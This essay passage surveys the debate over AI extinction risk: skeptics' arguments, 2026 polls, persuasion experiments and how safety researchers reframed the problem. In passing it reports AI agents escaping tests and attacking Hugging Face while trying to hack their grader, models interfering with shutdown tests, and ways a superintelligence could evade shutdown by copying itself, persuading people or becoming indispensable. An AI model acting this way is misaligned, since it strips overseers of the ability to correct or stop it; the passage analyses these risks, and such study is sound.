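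The podcast may make the debate look more technical than it usually is. Fridman has a technical background, chooses his guests and gives them hours to explain themselves. Someone who would post "too much *Terminator*" online either isn't invited or has to elaborate. The models were instructed to filter out digressions, which may have removed some jokes and film references. So the study shows that prominent skeptics have technical objections when they have time to give them, but it can't show which objections most people make, or which the same guests make in a short post.

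Leaving out Fridman's questions also hid what each guest was responding to. A guest who said "just unplug it" might have been answering a question about *2001* or one about instrumental convergence. The original transcripts still contain those questions, so someone could check. The study also combines statements from different years, and a guest who saw no near-term path to superintelligence in 2018 may have changed their mind by 2026.

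### The distraction argument

Some widespread objections don't fit neatly under either framing because they are about what people should do. Swoboda and colleagues took three arguments that skeptics often make in newspapers and interviews and rewrote each as a list of premises, without attributing the finished versions to any particular critic. Listing the premises makes it easy to see which one is weak, but a critic can always reply that the real argument was a different one.

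Their version of the distraction argument has two premises:

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, helps technology executives dominate policy debates while they ask to regulate themselves, lets companies steer discussion toward the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that doesn't exist yet.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts people from the harm AI does today.

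For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it happens, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. They found no evidence for the claim about investment, and the other claims are little stronger. Executives already had power over policy in many industries, and in tobacco and energy they used it to downplay dangers. In 2024 Gavin Newsom, California's governor, signed laws on deepfakes but vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models. Swoboda and colleagues challenge the second premise with evidence that interest in AI ethics grew or held steady while talk of extinction increased. They concede that there may be some trade-offs. For example, removing biased material from training data helps with a present harm but may do nothing about a system that resists correction.

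This evidence shows that the claim of distraction is unproven, but it doesn't rule distraction out. Newsom is only one governor, and interest in AI ethics might have grown faster without the competition. Experiments are a better way to test for distraction because they can compare readers who have just heard about extinction with readers who haven't.

Critics also have a better argument than the one in the two premises. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues start from the fact that attention is finite. Governments pass only so many laws a year, and researchers can't study every danger at once. Richards and colleagues compare rogue AI to an asteroid strike, which could also be catastrophic but on which humanity spends little. They also describe conflicts that extra attention wouldn't remove. For instance, restricting the open release of AI models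 might stop a dangerous system from spreading, but it could also make AI less transparent and help a few companies monopolize it. They object only to making extinction from AI a global priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war, and don't want research on existential risk to stop.

This version of the argument doesn't depend on hype or anybody's motives. But finite attention only means that people have to rank dangers. It doesn't determine which should come first. Richards and colleagues rank rogue AI low because they consider it "extremely unlikely." If it had a 5 percent chance of happening this century, it would be far more likely than a civilization-ending asteroid, and finite attention would be a reason to focus on it more. The argument therefore depends on how likely rogue AI is, a technical question that people often use the argument to avoid.

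The critics are right to reject one argument from the other side. Yampolskiy tells people who think superintelligence is almost impossible that even the tiniest probability counts when multiplied by "the infinite value of the Universe." Richards and colleagues compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so the method can't help anyone decide whether to give priority to an asteroid, a plague or a rogue AI. A serious case for giving priority to AI has to argue that the probability isn't tiny.

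### Human frailty and checkpoints

According to the argument from human frailty, AI can cause a catastrophe only through human failings such as carelessness, malice or poor foresight. People already have good reasons to guard against these failings, so they have little need to spend much on scenarios about superintelligence. The podcast guests who saw human misuse as the danger made a similar point.

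Swoboda and colleagues doubt that human failings are always necessary. Several research groups might each act sensibly and still produce something dangerous when someone combines their work. A defender could count failing to coordinate as a human failing, but by that standard every accident with any technology involves one, and the premise wouldn't distinguish AI from other technologies. The conclusion is also open to objection, because people may have to study the scenarios to find out which failings matter most.

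The critics' best reply is that flawed systems could do enormous damage long before anyone builds a superintelligence. Richards and colleagues mention the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which only has to follow a simple stored rule. Here skeptics use a film to make a good technical point. The attack on Hugging Face in 2026 partly supports them, since by Melanie Mitchell's account human carelessness helped the agents get out. But more care wouldn't have revealed why the agents behaved as they did afterward, which someone studying loss of control would want to know.

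The third argument, about checkpoints, is the serious version of "switch it off." Pinker wrote that the way to deal with a malevolent, tamperproof doomsday computer is simple: "don't build one." Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice an AI trying to exterminate them and turn the computers off. Swoboda and colleagues combine such remarks into five points at which people could intervene:

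1. They can decide not to build a dangerous superintelligence.
2. They can keep control of the resources it needs.
3. They can stop short of automating the whole economy.
4. They can refuse it access to weapons of mass destruction.
5. They can shut it down.

The argument shows only that people *could* prevent a catastrophe. Most people who warn about AI agree with that, and the 2023 pause letter was an attempt to use the first checkpoint. The argument is reassuring only if it also shows that people *will* act in time. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that they will, because AI models can gain new abilities unexpectedly and companies under competitive pressure have reasons to play down the danger. They observe that no leading laboratory joined the 2023 pause. Anthropic's training delay in November 2026 is a modest exception.

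They are even less hopeful about the other four checkpoints, which they place after a superintelligence arrives. Such a system could earn money by trading, persuade people to help it, break into military networks and copy itself to many places before anyone tried to turn it off. It might also make itself so important to power grids and banks that turning it off would cause a disaster. The Hugging Face attack is a partial answer to Schmidt's question about noticing, since by Ball's account the operators weren't paying attention. Schmidt himself called AI an existential risk in 2023, though he was thinking mainly of malicious use.

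A critic can fairly reply that this takes for granted a machine that plans, persuades and hacks far better than people. Such a machine would defeat an off switch almost by definition, and the harder question is how it would get that far. Richards and colleagues point out that AI depends on people to mine metals, make chips, build power plants and lay cables, and they write that robotics is advancing much more slowly than software. Until machines can run the whole supply chain, an AI that killed everyone would also end its own existence, and a superintelligent one would presumably realize that. Automating the supply chain would take a long time, and people could intervene at each major step.

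The argument that an AI system would need people alive is a good answer to concerns about sudden extermination, but a much weaker one to concerns about loss of control. Such a system could still take control from people, just as a dictator who depends on farmers for food can still rule them. This weakness is easy to miss because Swoboda and colleagues, like many of the critics they discuss, define existential risk mainly as extinction.

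The reply also depends on dangerous abilities arriving gradually, which is the forecast LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about. If they do, people will encounter weak versions of the problem first and can learn from them. The critics hope for cases like the shutdown tests by Schlatter and colleagues, which revealed the interference in models that people could still switch off.

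## What surveys and experiments on the public have found

Some commentators believe that ordinary people find the idea of an AI catastrophe laughable. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) describes a book talk by Paris Marx, a left-wing critic of the technology industry. The audience laughed when Wennerberg asked why activists who warn of extinction seem so disconnected from people who protest against data centers. He concluded that very few "normies" outside a small community take the warnings very seriously.

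Polls from the same autumn don't support him, since most Americans said they were worried about exactly this. But polls can easily overstate how much an issue matters to people, and experiments on what changes people's minds are much rarer.

### What Americans told pollsters in 2026

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 30, 2026) found that 38 percent of American adults were very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, 35 percent were somewhat concerned, and 11 percent were not concerned at all. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published the same month, found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. The second worry is closer to the technical claim because it is about harm caused by the AI's own behavior.

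Politico asked over 2,000 adults how likely it was that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Landymore (2026) reports in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* that about two thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance. Seventeen percent were "almost certain" that AI could wipe everyone out, and 22 percent thought the risk was very small or nonexistent.

These questions are vague in ways that probably raise the numbers. A person who thinks there is a 2 percent chance of extinction can sensibly be "very concerned" that AI "could potentially" cause it. "Moderate" might mean 5 percent to one respondent and 40 percent to another. Even respondents who were almost certain may have meant that AI will become powerful enough to destroy humanity, not that it will. The polls are good evidence that most Americans don't dismiss the danger, but not of how likely they think it is.

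Timing may also have affected these results, because the argument over Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was still in the news when these pollsters published. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) partly checks this by comparing five surveys for the website Our World in Data. Four of the five took place between March and July, before Coxon resigned, and in every one more people were negative about AI than positive. In the Pew Research Center's June survey, 52 percent were more concerned than excited about AI, 9 percent were more excited than concerned, and 37 percent chose a middle answer. When Pew first asked in 2021, with slightly different wording, concerned people outnumbered excited ones by only about two to one.

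In March, 55 percent of Americans told Quinnipiac they expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. In September, after that month's alarm, 53 percent did. The warnings therefore seem to have had little effect on people's general view of AI, which was already negative. They may have had more effect on fears about survival.

Roser included only surveys that recruit people at random, because anyone can sign up for an opt-in online panel and some who do will answer carelessly. In one opt-in poll he cites, 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Pew put the same question to a randomly recruited panel and got 3 percent. If Politico used an opt-in panel, a similar error could greatly inflate the 17 percent in its poll who were almost certain that AI could destroy humanity. Such an error couldn't account for Quinnipiac's 73 percent, because Quinnipiac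 calls randomly generated telephone numbers.

Wennerberg's story and the polls can both be accurate. People who attend a talk by a technology critic aren't a random sample of the public, and if a quarter of the country is unconcerned, there are easily enough such people to fill a bookshop. The audience may also have been laughing at the activists. Someone can worry about AI and still find it funny that protesters would chain themselves to the gates of OpenAI's headquarters, as Wennerberg says some have.

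### Being worried when someone asks

*Salience* is how much an issue is on people's minds. A direct poll question doesn't measure it, because someone who had never thought about whether AI threatens human survival can still answer "somewhat concerned" when asked. To measure salience, researchers have to let people choose the subject themselves, make them rank one worry against another, or watch what they do.

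The Associated Press and the research organization NORC polled 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, Labow (2026) reports that 64 percent held that view, while 8 percent thought AI was developing too slowly. About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But nearly as many said the same about protecting workers, and most also rated the environment and the economy as highly important. Respondents could rate everything as important, so the results don't show what they would give up to keep AI under control.

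*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), the Associated Press's own story on the poll, describes loss of control as a worry that was "once the stuff of science fiction." The story also quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, whose main concern was jobs, including his own. He could picture self-driving trucks running on Interstate 35 all day and night. His example suggests that job loss comes to mind first for someone whose job is at stake, though he may well think that the government should keep AI under human control.

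Quinnipiac asked people whether they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. Fifty-two percent chose humans and 33 percent chose the agents. A third of the country is still a lot of people, after a month in which Coxon, Amodei and the president had argued about the danger. But it is less than half of the 73 percent who said they were concerned about survival. Many of those people may have been thinking of a terrorist using a chatbot rather than a machine that resists shutdown.

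In 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, asked people to name events that might cause human extinction, showed them an article or video about the danger from AI, and asked again. More people named AI the second time. An open question like this is a good test of salience the first time someone answers it, but the second answer is much less useful because the researchers had just drawn people's attention to AI. The increase might have vanished by the following week.

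Older research suggests that people used to think little about existential risk. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study in which Americans worried more about concrete problems, such as losing their jobs, than about extinction. This may have changed since AI agents escaped from tests in the summer of 2026, but the polls from that autumn can't show whether it has, because they mostly measured how concerned people said they were.

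People can be worried about AI risk when asked but seldom think about it otherwise. This difference between concern and salience may explain why both sides of the debate feel outnumbered. People who warn about extinction see little public action and conclude that nobody believes them, while skeptics see a poll in which 73 percent are worried and conclude that the warnings have frightened everyone.

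### Whether people believe the companies

Only 26 percent of respondents to Politico's poll thought AI leaders were warning about existential risk as a marketing stunt. The hype argument is therefore much less popular with the public than among commentators. Landymore calls the people who doubt the companies' sincerity "a loud minority" and concludes that the public is largely "buying what AI leaders are saying."

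That conclusion goes too far, because someone who doesn't call the warnings a stunt may think they are sincere but mistaken, or may have no opinion. When Quinnipiac asked Americans directly how much trust they had in the leaders of AI companies, 45 percent said none at all, 29 percent said not so much, and only 3 percent said a lot.

Quinnipiac asked the same people both questions. If 73 percent were concerned about survival and 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, then at least 47 percent of Americans gave both answers (73 + 74 − 100 = 47). They distrust these leaders while sharing a fear that the leaders have voiced.

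Many people already distrust the speakers and worry anyway, which makes it less likely that an argument about the speakers' motives will stop people worrying. Distrust can even add to the worry, since a person who thinks the companies are reckless has more reason to fear what they build. The poll also suggests that people's concern doesn't depend on believing what the companies say, although it can't show what the concern does depend on. Some people may have seen the argument about shutdown, and others may have read about the attack on Hugging Face or watched many films about AI.

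The policy answers fit this combination of fear and distrust. Eighty-six percent supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development, and 9 percent opposed it. Respondents would have less reason to want independent standards if they trusted the companies, and little reason to accept slower development if they thought the danger was invented.

### Party and ideology

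In 2023, American liberals and conservatives were about equally likely to worry that AI would end humanity. Since then, the share of worried liberals has risen from 42 to 61 percent, while the share of conservatives has gone from 45 to 44, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Other polls also found a gap, but its size varied widely with the question. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that Democrats were almost twice as likely as Republicans to call the risks of AI very serious in a September 18 to 21 survey it ran for *The Economist*.

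| Opinion | Left | Right | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's risks are very serious (YouGov) | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| AI is developing too fast (Labow) | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| Worried that AI will end humanity (YouGov) | 61% | 44% | 17 |
| Development should pause (Landymore) | 58% | 44% | 14 |
| At least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity (Landymore) | 70% | 60% | 10 |
| More concerned than excited (Roser) | 56% | 49% | 7 |

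"Left" and "right" mean Democrats and Republicans in three of the rows, liberals and conservatives in one, and 2024 voters for Kamala Harris and Donald Trump in the two from Politico's poll, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. Still, the widest gaps are over how serious the risks are and whether AI is moving too fast, both of which had become political slogans by September. Harris and Trump voters differed much less on Politico's question about AI destroying humanity.

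In the AP-NORC poll, which began interviewing ten days after President Trump called the danger a hoax, a majority of Republicans still thought AI was developing too fast, and only 31 percent of all adults approved of how he was dealing with AI. A later Reuters/Ipsos poll found that most voters thought neither the Trump administration nor Congress was taking AI's risks seriously enough, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026).

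Conservatives' concern about AI has stayed about level since 2023, while AI became far more capable and liberals became far more worried. Politicians whom conservatives trust may have kept that concern from growing by mocking it. Alternatively, liberals may have been reacting against an administration that had sided with the AI industry. To tell these explanations apart, a pollster would have to interview the same people before and after a politician made such a remark, and include some who hadn't heard it.

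The laughter at Marx's talk is harder to explain by ideology, since the audience had come to hear a left-wing critic and liberals are now the more worried group. A better guess is that the audience followed technology criticism closely, as most liberals probably don't, and had heard the argument that apocalypse stories are advertising. Marx himself has called them a "science fictional storyline" that promotes the companies' products.

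### Researchers and the public

AI researchers estimate the danger to be lower than the public's answers might suggest. In the 2023 survey that O'Donovan and colleagues criticized, Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The 1,321 researchers who answered this question gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, according to Kestin and Soares (2026) in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

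The mean is much higher than the median because some researchers gave very large numbers. Grace and colleagues also asked about extinction in several other ways, and wording affects researchers' answers as it does everyone else's. This may be why Alexander could cite a survey in which over half of researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of something that bad.

The experts' 5 percent can't be compared directly with the two thirds of Americans who saw a "moderate" chance, because the first is a typical probability and the second is a share of people. The figures therefore don't show that the public is far more frightened than the experts. If most Americans consider a 5 percent chance of extinction moderate, which isn't an odd use of the word, the two groups could agree completely.

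Brauner and colleagues made a fairer comparison by having 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts each rate 15 short scenarios, drawn at random from the same set of 71. The scenarios ranged from "AI creates many jobs" to "AI considers humans as a threat." The experts generally thought the scenarios more likely to happen than the public did. They also saw less risk and more benefit in them.

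The experts were calmer than the public even though they expected more from AI. They also gave risk less weight relative to benefit when they judged the overall value of a development. However, Brauner and colleagues' averages cover all kinds of scenarios. People who choose a career in AI also presumably liked the technology to begin with, so the results don't show whether the public would worry less if it knew more.

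Other research that Brauner and colleagues review conflicts on that question. One study found that people who knew more about ChatGPT saw AI as riskier, and another found that people more familiar with AI trusted it more. These studies give mixed support to the idea that education reduces either fear or complacency.

### Experiments with films and headlines

A survey can show that people who watch science fiction films are more worried about AI, but not that the films caused the worry. In an experiment, researchers randomly assign people to see different material, so any other differences between the groups should be due to chance. If the groups then give different answers, the material is probably the cause.

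For *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018), the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter asked Americans about their taste in science fiction and about fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. Some respondents answered the questions about popular culture first, which reminded them of science fiction films before they gave their opinion of the weapons.

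People who had watched more frightening films about armed AI were more opposed to autonomous weapons. Among the heaviest consumers of science fiction, a reminder of such films strengthened this link. This does not fit the view that films lead people to laugh at the danger.

Young and Carpenter could randomize only the reminder, though, not people's history of watching films, and those who seek out films about killer robots may differ from other people in many ways. Their results may also not carry over to the loss-of-control argument. People already accept that armies might build autonomous weapons, so a film can make the weapons more alarming without having to make them more believable. Someone who hears that a superintelligence might resist shutdown first has to decide whether such a thing could exist, and a film reference may make that harder to believe.

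Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the distraction argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, they showed different groups news headlines about catastrophic risk from AI, harms that AI already causes, or its benefits. They had published their plans in advance, which prevented them from choosing a convenient analysis after seeing the data.

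Headlines about AI catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Whichever headlines they had read, participants worried more about these present harms than about extinction. If talk of extinction made people less concerned about other problems in the short term, an experiment of this size should have had a good chance of detecting it.

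This is the best available evidence against the distraction argument, and it is considerably stronger than Swoboda and colleagues' evidence from legislation and trends in public interest. But critics such as Richards and colleagues can accept the result without giving up the argument, because a questionnaire doesn't require participants to divide limited attention between risks. They can answer "very concerned" about both extinction and bias. The experiments also measured the effect of a few headlines, whereas the critics object to years of coverage.

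A closer test would give each participant $10 to divide among charities working on different AI problems, after showing some of them a headline about extinction. If those who saw the headline gave less to groups working on present harms, the critics would be right about money, which is a limited resource, even though Hoes and Gilardi are right about concern.

### Two live audiences

On March 11, 2026, about 180 people attended a public talk at Harvard University by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His recent book with Yudkowsky argues that building a superintelligence would kill everyone. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models may be better at interpreting human values because they learn from human writing. The audience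 asked questions for the last 13 minutes.

Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience anonymously before and after. They adapted the question from Grace and colleagues, but told people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded," and offered seven ranges instead of asking for a number. They could match the answers of 89 people who completed both surveys.

The median answer rose from the 40 to 60 percent range to the 60 to 80 percent range. This apparent 20-point jump is partly due to the width of the ranges. When Kestin and Soares assigned each range its midpoint, the mean rose by about 6 points, from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Most people didn't change their answer. Of the 35 who did, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

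Who moved depended strongly on how much people said they had already heard about the subject.

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One person had heard nothing. Among the 15 people who knew a little, nine moved up and none moved down. If each of the nine had been equally likely to move either way, all of them would have moved up only once in 512 times, so chance is a poor explanation. The evidence for experts is much weaker, because 20 percent of ten people is only two, and two people moving at random would move in the same direction half the time.

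Ruling out chance doesn't establish that the arguments changed people's minds, because the study had no control group of similar people who answered both surveys without hearing the talk. Some of the audience may have raised their estimates because the speaker they had just heard for an hour clearly hoped they would. Anonymity reduces that pressure but doesn't remove it. Others may have thought harder about the question the second time. The organizers could have created a simple control group by inviting twice as many people as the hall would hold, admitting half of them by lottery, and sending both surveys to everyone.

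The measure of familiarity has its own weakness, since Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event. People who had just learned a lot might decide in hindsight that they had known very little. That would place the people who changed their minds in the less familiar groups and exaggerate the pattern in the table.

The audience was also self-selected and did not resemble the public. People had chosen to spend an evening at a talk on an alarming subject, and 93 percent of them agreed before it began that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 poll of American voters, 70 percent agreed with the same statement, and in a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates, only about 40 percent did. An hour with Soares might have persuaded those undergraduates more, since they had more room to change their views, or it might have irritated them. Soares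 also had an interest in the outcome because he was both the speaker and an author of the study, although he and Kestin acknowledge most of these limits.

Before the talk, people in the Harvard audience who knew the arguments well gave about the same probabilities as people who had barely heard of them. In Field's survey of AI experts, by contrast, greater familiarity went with greater concern. Self-selection could explain the difference, because newcomers who aren't worried have little reason to attend a talk. Still, the Harvard result suggests that we can't assume people worry more simply because they have read more.

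At Harvard, newcomers ended the evening with higher estimates than people who knew the subject well. They may have had the most to learn, or they may have been hearing the case for the first time, from someone very practiced at making it, and not yet have heard the best replies. A third survey a month later would help show which explanation is right, because an effect of hearing one side should shrink as people hear the other.

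In June 2023, the Munk Debates, a Canadian series, held a debate in Toronto on the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for the motion, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against it. About two thirds of the audience supported the motion beforehand, and slightly fewer did afterward. The series awards victory to the side that gains votes, so LeCun and Mitchell won, although most of the audience still disagreed with them.

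Many more people could have changed sides than the small change suggests. If 15 percent of the audience had switched to the skeptics and 12 percent had switched away from them, the result would be the same as if only 3 percent had switched to the skeptics. Kestin and Soares could distinguish these cases because they matched each person's answers, which isn't possible with only two totals. The Toronto audience had also bought tickets to a debate on the subject, which is another form of self-selection.

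The results of the two events are consistent with people simply moving toward the case they have just heard. The Harvard audience heard one advocate and a moderator who raised objections, and moved toward the advocate's position. The Toronto audience heard two able advocates on each side and hardly moved. But the events were almost three years apart, in different countries, with different speakers and questions, so the comparison is weak evidence for this explanation.

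### Adding ridicule to an argument

Pollsters ask what people think of a danger, while experimenters have mostly varied how people hear about it. Young and Carpenter varied reminders of films, Hoes and Gilardi varied headlines, and Field gave people different essays. None of them tested the same technical argument with and without a joke or an accusation, which would be necessary to measure the effect of such replies in the public debate.

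In a simple version of such an experiment, every participant would read the same short explanation of why a system with a goal may resist shutdown. Some would read nothing more, and the others would also read one of three replies: that this is the plot of *The Terminator*, that the people who say it profit from fear, or that engineers can penalize a system for resisting. Participants would then estimate how likely the danger is and explain the original argument in their own words. If the *Terminator* reply lowered people's estimates without giving them any new objection, ridicule would be substituting for reasons. If people who read that reply also explained the argument less accurately, the film would have replaced the claim in their minds, as Yudkowsky suspected.

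The experiment would have to be large. Suppose that half of the people who read only the explanation consider the danger serious, and the joke lowers this to 45 percent. Researchers would need about 1,560 people in each group, far more than Field had, for an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard.

Researchers could also vary the speaker's tone, which Wennerberg considers the real problem. He complains that Evan Hubinger announced the risk of human extinction in the tone of a fun fact, and that the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris buried a similar warning under "dry qualifiers" in a very long post. Wennerberg thinks both are sincere, but says that anyone who expected the end of the world would be frantic. If most people reason as he does, a calm speaker will seem insincere. But Sergio, the software engineer, stops listening when he hears words like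 "catastrophic," which suggests that a frantic speaker loses some listeners at once. Different people may react in different ways, and researchers could test a calm and a frightened version of the same speech to find out how many react each way.

The charge that a speaker has an ulterior motive needs a more careful test, because it is sometimes a sound reply. Half of the participants could read the argument about shutdown, and the other half could read a company's report of a private test. The charge should weaken only the report, because readers have to trust the company about the test but can judge the argument for themselves. If it lowered belief in both by the same amount, people would be treating a reason to distrust the source as a flaw in the argument.

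## What communicators have tried

People who want the public to take the loss-of-control argument seriously have known for more than a decade that listeners tend to mistake it for science fiction or marketing. They have tried rewording the argument, signing public statements about it, dramatizing it and resigning from their jobs over it. Hardly anyone has measured whether these methods work, so most of the evidence is about what happened afterward, which may have had other causes.

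### Taking the robots out of the picture

In November 2014 the website Edge published *The Myth Of AI*, a talk by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, along with replies from other thinkers. Lanier said that fear of AI re-created old religious ideas, with superintelligence in the role of a god. He also made the technical argument that if someone worked out how to 3-D print cheap drones that kill people, it would make little difference whether terrorists or an algorithm sent them out, because the drones would do the damage. He wanted people to deal with the drones and stop worrying about the algorithm.

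Russell replied in "Of Myths and Moonshine." He thought many contributors were answering bad arguments, in which a machine spontaneously becomes conscious and evil, and ignoring the better ones by Omohundro and Bostrom. So he restated the worry without a robot, as a machine that is very good at making decisions, meaning decisions that serve whatever objective people gave it.

His main point comes from the mathematics of optimization. If an objective depends on only some of the variables that a system controls, the system will often push the others to extremes. For example, a factory controller whose only objective is output will turn off a smoke filter that reduces output by 1 percent, or even 0.01 percent, because clean air isn't part of its objective. This also weakens Lanier's advice, which works best when people can list the dangerous devices in advance, since few people would have listed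 the switch on a smoke filter.

Russell still used stories. He compared the problem to the tales of King Midas and the genie in the lamp, in which people suffer because they get exactly what they asked for.

The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* made a similar correction for general readers. It mocked a typical news story, with a headline about Stephen Hawking and the rise of robots above a picture of an armed machine. It said such stories combine three misconceptions: that the worry is about consciousness, about evil and about robots. Its own examples were a heat-seeking missile, which pursues its target whether or not it feels anything, and people who flood an anthill to build a dam but don't hate ants.

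Corrections like these can go out of date. The institute also listed as a myth the idea that people who worry about AI think superhuman AI is only a few years away. When the page appeared, most of them expected it to take decades, but by 2026 some of the best-known were talking about 2027 or 2030. Skeptics can use the same format. AI Myths' *Superintelligence is coming soon* treats superintelligence as the myth and criticizes "wild sci-fi stories." Someone who reads both pages still has to look at the arguments to decide which claim is mistaken.

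Researchers have also asked journalists to illustrate AI stories differently. Teemu Roos, a Finnish AI researcher, warns interviewers not to use Terminator images if they want to speak to him again, according to FCAI's *Sci-fi imagery linked to artificial intelligence tells the wrong story*. In BBC News' *Why Terminator* (2019), the AI ethics researcher Joanna Bryson suggested showing the cubicles of the people who build AI. The BBC illustrated that article with a killer robot and admitted at the end that readers might not have clicked on it otherwise.

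LeCun recalled a time when every article about AI came with a picture of the Terminator, but said he was seeing fewer of them, according to The A.V. Club's *Facebook's AI head wants us to stop worrying about Terminators*. LSE's *We need better AI imagery for better science communication* (2022), however, complained that Terminators were widespread in coverage of a Google employee's claim that a chatbot was sentient. AIhub's *Visuals of AI in the military domain* (2024) described articles about autonomous weapons illustrated with red-eyed humanoids from stock-image databases. None of these sources counted pictures over time, so LeCun could still be right about the trend.

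People who objected to the robot pictures disagreed about the danger. The Future of Life Institute wanted the robots removed so that readers would take the risk seriously. Edward Grefenstette, a researcher at Facebook, told the BBC that the films created misplaced fears of uncontrollable AI, and that "that's not going to happen." A newspaper could satisfy both by using a photograph of a data center instead, but that wouldn't help readers judge which of them was right.

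### Restating the problem in engineering terms

The White House held a series of symposia on AI research in the summer of 2016. In *Transcript*, an interview for the Future of Life Institute, Conn (2016) described researchers at the symposia who insisted that long-term worries could wait, but discussed control and transparency as soon as they turned to their own work. This suggested that they might accept these worries if someone described them in the researchers' own terms.

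Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, did that. They wrote about "accidents," meaning unintended and harmful behavior that comes from poor design, and used an office cleaning robot to illustrate five kinds of problem:

- **Side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
- **Reward hacking:** a robot rewarded for seeing no mess switches off its own vision.
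- **Scalable oversight:** the robot can't ask a person about every object before throwing it away.
- **Safe exploration:** while learning, the robot tries a wet mop on an electrical outlet.
- **Distributional shift:** habits that were safe in an office are dangerous in a factory.

Amodei, who had recently moved from Google to OpenAI, told Conn he found Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought-provoking but said researchers should for now stick to the kinds of systems people had already built. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* warned that extreme scenarios can lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision." Olah (2016) said much the same in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, the post announcing the paper on Google's research blog.

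The cleaning robot example did more than make the subject respectable. It also showed how a sensible safeguard can lead a machine to resist its owners, without superintelligence or malice. One obvious way to protect the vase is to penalize the robot for changing the room, by subtracting from its reward an amount that grows with the distance *d*(*sᵢ*, *s*₀) between the room's current state, *sᵢ*, and its starting state, *s*₀. The robot will now go around the vase. But the penalty grows no matter who changes the room, so the robot also has a reason to stop people from moving the furniture.

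Amodei and colleagues also considered penalizing a robot for having influence over its surroundings, measured by how much information its actions can convey. By that measure, a button that cuts the power to a million homes counts as a single bit of influence, because the robot can only press it or not.

Much of the paper's vocabulary became standard in the field. The idea of reward hacking has held up well, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 tried to hack the program that graded them.

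But readers could accept all five problems and conclude only that AI needs careful engineering, as elevators do. The paper mentioned shutdown in passing as an interesting problem and left out most of the reasoning connecting a broken vase to a catastrophe. The discussion also quickly returned to folklore. When Amodei explained the vase in the interview, Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, said it sounded like the classic story of the genie.

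The field changed its name around the same time. Since 2001, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, had used the term "Friendly AI", which could suggest a robot with a pleasant personality. Russell's 2014 essay instead referred to the "value alignment problem". In *When was the term AI alignment coined?*, a LessWrong discussion, Rob Bensinger of MIRI remembered Russell suggesting the word "alignment" to the institute that year. Another participant asked Russell in person, and he said he hadn't coined it. *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety?* traces how "AI alignment" spread through a newsletter and an online forum in 2018, then to Wikipedia and the title of a popular book in 2020.

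The new word, "alignment", made the subject easier to discuss in a company. One reader of Russell's essay pointed out that a trading firm with software that rewrites itself would pay to know whether the software would keep trying to make money, even if the firm had no interest in saving humanity. But the word was ambiguous. MIRI used it for any technical work that would get good results from very powerful systems, while other researchers used it for making systems that try to do what their users want. By the narrower definition, a chatbot that willingly helps a user commit fraud is aligned. When a company announces that its latest model is well aligned, listeners can't tell whether it has made progress on controlling a superintelligence or on following instructions.

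### One sentence and many signatures

A careful joint statement can still lead to alarming news coverage. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter about making AI safe and beneficial. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* called it remarkably even-handed and criticized CNET and the BBC for their headlines about it.

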